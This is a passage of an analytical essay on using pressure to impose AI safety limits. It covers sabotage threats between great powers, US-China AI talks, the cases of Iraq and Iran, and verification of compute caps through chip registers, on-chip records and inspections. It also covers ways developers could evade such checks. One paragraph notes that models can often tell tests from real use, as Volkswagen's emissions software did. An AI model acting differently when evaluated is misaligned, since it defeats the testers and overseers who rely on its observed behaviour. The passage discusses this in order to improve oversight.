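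Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state has good reason to attack a rival's project before it is finished, whether the rival would lose control of the system or use it to dominate others. They add that large AI projects are fragile because an intruder can disrupt a long training run. A state that expects its rivals to interfere has less reason to start such a project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible responses that escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position and should try to make it more stable. Governments could tell one another which projects would provoke a response, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that rivals don't mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

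The proposed threat of sabotage has two advantages over sanctions. It is mostly deterrence, which Schelling thought easier than compellence, and the penalty removes what the target hopes to gain. A state that expects someone to wreck its project before completion has little to gain by holding out. But only a few countries could make the threat credibly, and most middle powers could not. The threat would also deter only a race to dominance, because sabotage cannot make anyone admit outside testers or report incidents.

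Detection is a serious difficulty. AI capabilities grow step by step, and the same data centre can serve customers on one day and train a dangerous model on the next. An important advance may consist of a better training method, which no satellite can see. Warnings would therefore often be wrong. Suppose a state believes there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Its spies would notice 80 percent of real bids, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

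0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent

Seven alarms in ten would be false. A state that acted on all of them would mostly attack ordinary projects, and its rival would learn that holding back did not protect it from attack. That would lower r in the inequality and make the threat much weaker. Inspections could reduce false alarms, but they need the rival's agreement.

Escalation is the other main objection. The rival would probably have nuclear weapons, and it might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. If it expects the saboteur to avoid that risk, it may not believe the threat. If it does believe the threat, it has reason to hide its work, protect its data centres or strike first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND were among the early critics who doubted such a standoff would be stable. Defenders can answer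 that covert sabotage is deniable and far less provocative than bombing, but mild sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

The threat also depends on governments believing that superintelligence is close and dangerous. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both governments came to share that fear, they might not need to threaten each other.

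### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been discussing AI risks on and off since 2023. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks in November 2023, and officials met once, in Geneva, in May 2024. Six months later the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not produce any inspections or limits on training.

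Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts did not expect a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for one. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw more hope for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments saying the dialogue would next meet in or by November.

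According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

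Trump announced that the United States and China would set up "joint guardrails," but KJZZ notes that he did not say what these would cover or when negotiations would start. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," and that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The Chinese account was similarly general. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

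There is little sign that pressure produced these promises. Neither government is known to have offered the other chips or minerals in return for a commitment on AI safety. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it would have had reason to offer to relax them if it had been using them to obtain safety commitments. Bessent also said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

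Pressure may have affected the mood of the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing urgently wanted to stop export controls from escalating and saw Trump as its best hope. Agreeing with him about AI was an easy way to please him, because nobody has defined "involved" in the promise and nobody will check whether it is kept.

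Shared fear probably explains more. Even a government that opposes a slowdown may want to hear about a rival's AI accident before mistaking it for an attack. Domestic politics also played a part. Trump had long argued that regulation would help China win the race, but by the time he announced the guardrails, he was saying that the technology "may be too super." A series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against unlimited construction of data centres.

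Fear has not yet brought the two governments close to accepting a limit on AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the slowdown that Amodei and Altman had called for. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount," although he accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that the status of the new dialogue and incident channel was unclear because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the forum that the two governments still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

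## Whether constraints accepted under pressure last

A target that accepts a limit only to escape a penalty would still rather not comply, so it may sign and then cheat. The sender also has reason to keep up some pressure afterwards, either as insurance against cheating or to get something more, and that pressure makes cheating more tempting.

In the earlier invented case, a developer expects to lose $5 billion if it refuses the $3 billion of testing and $4 billion if it complies honestly. It could also sign and then fake the tests. Its expected loss would then be $1 billion if nobody noticed, because the government might close the market anyway, and $5 billion if the government found out. If d is the chance of detection, cheating costs 1 + 4d billion dollars on average, which is less than honest compliance if d is below 75 percent.

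For a target that fears no further demands, honest compliance is the best choice only when

**d × r × q × S > V**

The earlier ceiling must therefore be multiplied by the chance of detection. Doubling the penalty to $20 billion would lower the required chance to 37.5 percent, while doubts about relief would raise it. With the original $10 billion penalty, if r fell from 0.8 to 0.6, even certain detection would barely be enough.

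### Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons materials, and to let inspectors check. The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq since Iraq invaded Kuwait. It promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once it agreed Iraq had disarmed.

Iraq first hid part of its arsenal. In the summer of 1991, after inspectors caught it moving nuclear equipment, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and got rid of many of the records. Until July 1995, it denied having made biological weapons. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents.

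UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical weapons, mostly between 1992 and 1994. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons by itself and ended its nuclear programme. But Iraq had no good way to prove this. For example, it said it had destroyed 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, but traces in the soil could show only that it had dumped some. An AI developer that deleted a dangerous model would similarly be unable to prove that no copy survived.

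Even proof of compliance might not have ended the sanctions. A month after the Council's promise, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. The United States could block the Council's agreement, so these statements pushed r towards zero. Iraq began restricting UN weapons inspections in August 1998 and ended its cooperation with the inspectors on the day President Clinton signed that year's law. The law was probably not the cause, since the restrictions came first. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December, and inspectors did not return for four years.

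Saddam kept others uncertain partly because, as he told an American interrogator after his capture, he feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Inspections and sanctions had kept Iraq disarmed for twelve years, but the Survey Group concluded that he still meant to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended.

### Iran

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed resolutions requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or bombs. Iran ignored most of their requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved.

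The nuclear agreement of July 2015 let Iran keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67 percent, a level suited to power reactors. Iran had to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. By then the pressure from sanctions had increased, and Iran was being asked to give up less than under the earlier demand to suspend enrichment, so we can't tell from the agreement which change mattered more.

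On 16 January 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, certified that Iran had taken the required steps. The United States, the UN and the EU stopped applying most of their sanctions that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018).

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions. UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) quotes the head of the IAEA confirming at the time that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The term 1 − r represents this event, a penalty imposed on a target that had complied. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. In July 2019 inspectors found that it had begun to exceed them. Before the agreement Iran had not enriched uranium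 beyond about 20 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran kept to the limits on its nuclear program while it had sanctions relief and exceeded them after the United States reimposed sanctions. That counts against the idea that a coerced target will cheat as soon as the pressure eases. But the relief lasted little more than two years, too short a time to show what Iran would have done once the limits began to expire.

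Force then damaged the programme and made it harder to observe. In June 2025, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at one undamaged power plant, and that nobody outside Iran has been able to account for the highly enriched uranium since the 2025 strikes.

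Iran denies wanting a bomb, but a European official told Reuters that Iran now had "every incentive" to pursue a secret programme to deter another attack, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Western officials also believe that a significant part of the uranium is deep inside a mountain near the Natanz nuclear complex.

Iran and the United States each now want assurance that the other would keep an agreement. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that they signed a memorandum on 18 June giving them 60 days to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for the removal of sanctions, and that the period ended without a deal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after they signed. In Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock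 over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, he asks what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment.

Iran and the United States also disagree about who should move first. Iran wants the United States to lift its naval blockade, release frozen assets and let it sell oil before substantive talks begin, and offers only to discuss its nuclear programme later. The United States wants verifiable nuclear commitments from the outset. Whichever side makes a large concession first risks getting nothing in return. Small simultaneous steps would put less at stake each time, and Iran accepted such an arrangement in November 2013, about twenty months before the full agreement. It has less reason to trust one now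 because it has since seen a set of sanctions restored. Libya, by contrast, had already seen one set of sanctions lifted when it gave up its weapons.

### What inspectors could check in AI

The IAEA can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. AI inspectors would have to establish which chips a developer has, what it runs on them, and whether the model they test is the one the developer uses.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technology for dozens of possible measures on a scale from no working prototype to no remaining technological obstacle.

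| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, based on manufacturers' shipments | Missing chips | High | Older sales and smuggling leave gaps |
| Inspections of data centres | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | High | A count does not show what the chips compute |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips that someone has moved | Low | An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
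| Records kept by the chips | Forbidden training, or a model that differs from the declared one | Low | Tampering |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation, including false records | High | Someone must know about it and dare to report it |

Registers and inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres record how they use their chips and that inspectors check some of the records, perhaps by repeating part of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The inspectors would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

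The records would have to be nearly complete. The limit in the MIRI treaty is 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that, so a run of this size would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 90 percent of them, the remaining 10 percent would be enough for one forbidden run.

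On-chip records could close much of that gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to verify what the chip does and, if governments wish, enforce rules. Existing commercial designs probably could not withstand a determined government, and each side may suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. One remedy would be to attach two processors to each chip, one made by each rival bloc, and shut the chip down if their outputs differ.

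Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of the devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With only 100 compromised devices, the chance is about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching preparations for a large training run than at protecting a finished model, which a thief might extract with a single compromised device.

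Verification can combine several methods, so no single one has to be reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it 88 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The other three would together catch the violation only 66 percent of the time, which would not be enough to deter the developer in the invented case from cheating.

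Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the six produced a false alarm for an innocent developer 5 percent of the time, at least one would do so in about a quarter of cases. If the sender restored the penalty after every alarm, an honest target would have little reason to stay honest.

All of this is easiest for a limit on computing power. Few factories make advanced chips, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Research leaves much less evidence. A few people with a modest number of chips could find a better training method, and the same work might also be used for a legal product. Barnett and colleagues grade limits on training computation high for readiness, but grade defining forbidden research and monitoring researchers' computers only medium. Rival governments would also be very reluctant to let each other read what is on those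 computers.

Safety practice is hard to check for a different reason. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test, but will find it much harder to tell whether the staff really tried to make the model fail. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even inspectors with full access might be unable to verify many important properties.

### Keeping the letter of a rule

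Even a developer that passes every inspection may not have become safer. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer operations than a limit allows does not show that the limit was set at the right level. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that just meets the limit in two years will match one nine times larger today. A developer could also shift its effort to whatever the rule leaves out, for example by doing more reinforcement learning if the limit covered only pretraining.

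The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship and its guns. The signatories then competed to build cruisers of almost exactly the maximum size, until another treaty limited their numbers in 1930. Similarly, Nvidia more recently designed its H800 chip to satisfy the first American chip export rule.

Tests can fail in a similar way. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. This was fraud, but AI testers could run into the same problem even if the developer is honest, because some models can often distinguish a test from real use. Testers would need to see how a model behaves with its ordinary users, which requires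 much more access than asking it an agreed set of questions.

When rules are vague, organizations can evade them with measures that only look like compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which left unclear exactly what employers had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked. Judges could come to treat the safety plans that California and New York require in the same way.

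### When limits should end and how members may leave

The target of pressure will want to know when the penalty will stop and when the limit will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the second question for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power used to train a model. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed includes a goal that would end the treaty once achieved. They mostly have provisions for an unhappy member to leave.

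A fixed end date for the cap is simple to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that lifting the cap would be safe, because models below the cap may be safe when larger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparedness the most accurate guide to when the cap should end. An expert panel could judge that progress, though governments may not want to give a panel that much power.

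Finke recommends that the treaty run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A reluctant member could therefore easily escape the cap by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the conditions, which would reduce that risk.

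Members could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that starts building enough computing power to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly enough time to respond. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires a year's notice and the surrender of large clusters.

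Making a treaty easy to leave makes joining less risky, and a member that can leave openly has less reason to cheat in secret. But it also lets a coerced member leave as soon as whoever coerced it can no longer punish it. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is more plausible for governments that wanted the treaty than for those forced into it.

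### Decay and habit

Limits can lapse whether they were coerced or freely accepted. One view is that coerced limits lapse once the pressure eases because the target never changed its mind. Saddam's plans fit this view, and so does Google's decision to drop its promise not to develop AI for weapons, less than seven years after its staff forced the company to make it. But the United States freely agreed with the Soviet Union in 1972 to restrict missile defences, and it also left that treaty in 2002 when it wanted to build them.

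The opposing view is that limits become habitual. A company hires people to meet a rule, designs its products around it and begins to want its rivals to follow it. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied efforts to diversify management at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training did little, but employers that made particular staff responsible for results generally made progress. A safety rule may similarly last longer if it creates jobs inside the company for people with the authority to enforce it.

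Car makers in the United States split when the Trump administration set out to weaken fuel economy standards. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep improving fuel economy at close to the old rate. They had already invested in cleaner models and wanted to avoid meeting different standards in different states. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration. General Motors changed sides within weeks of Trump's defeat in 2020, which suggests it was responding more to the pressure it expected next than to habit.

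Whether a limit lasts may depend largely on how V changes. Giving up CFCs became easier as substitutes improved, so countries had less to gain by cheating. A cap on computing power would probably become more costly to keep each year, because better chips and training methods would increase what a developer could gain by breaking it. In the invented case, where the ceiling is $4 billion, a cap that cost $3 billion in the first year and $4.5 billion in the second would fail in the second year even with perfect detection. Testing and incident reports, however, should get cheaper with practice. A sender that can apply strong pressure only for a short time would therefore do better to demand outside testers and chip registers than a cap it would have to defend for decades.
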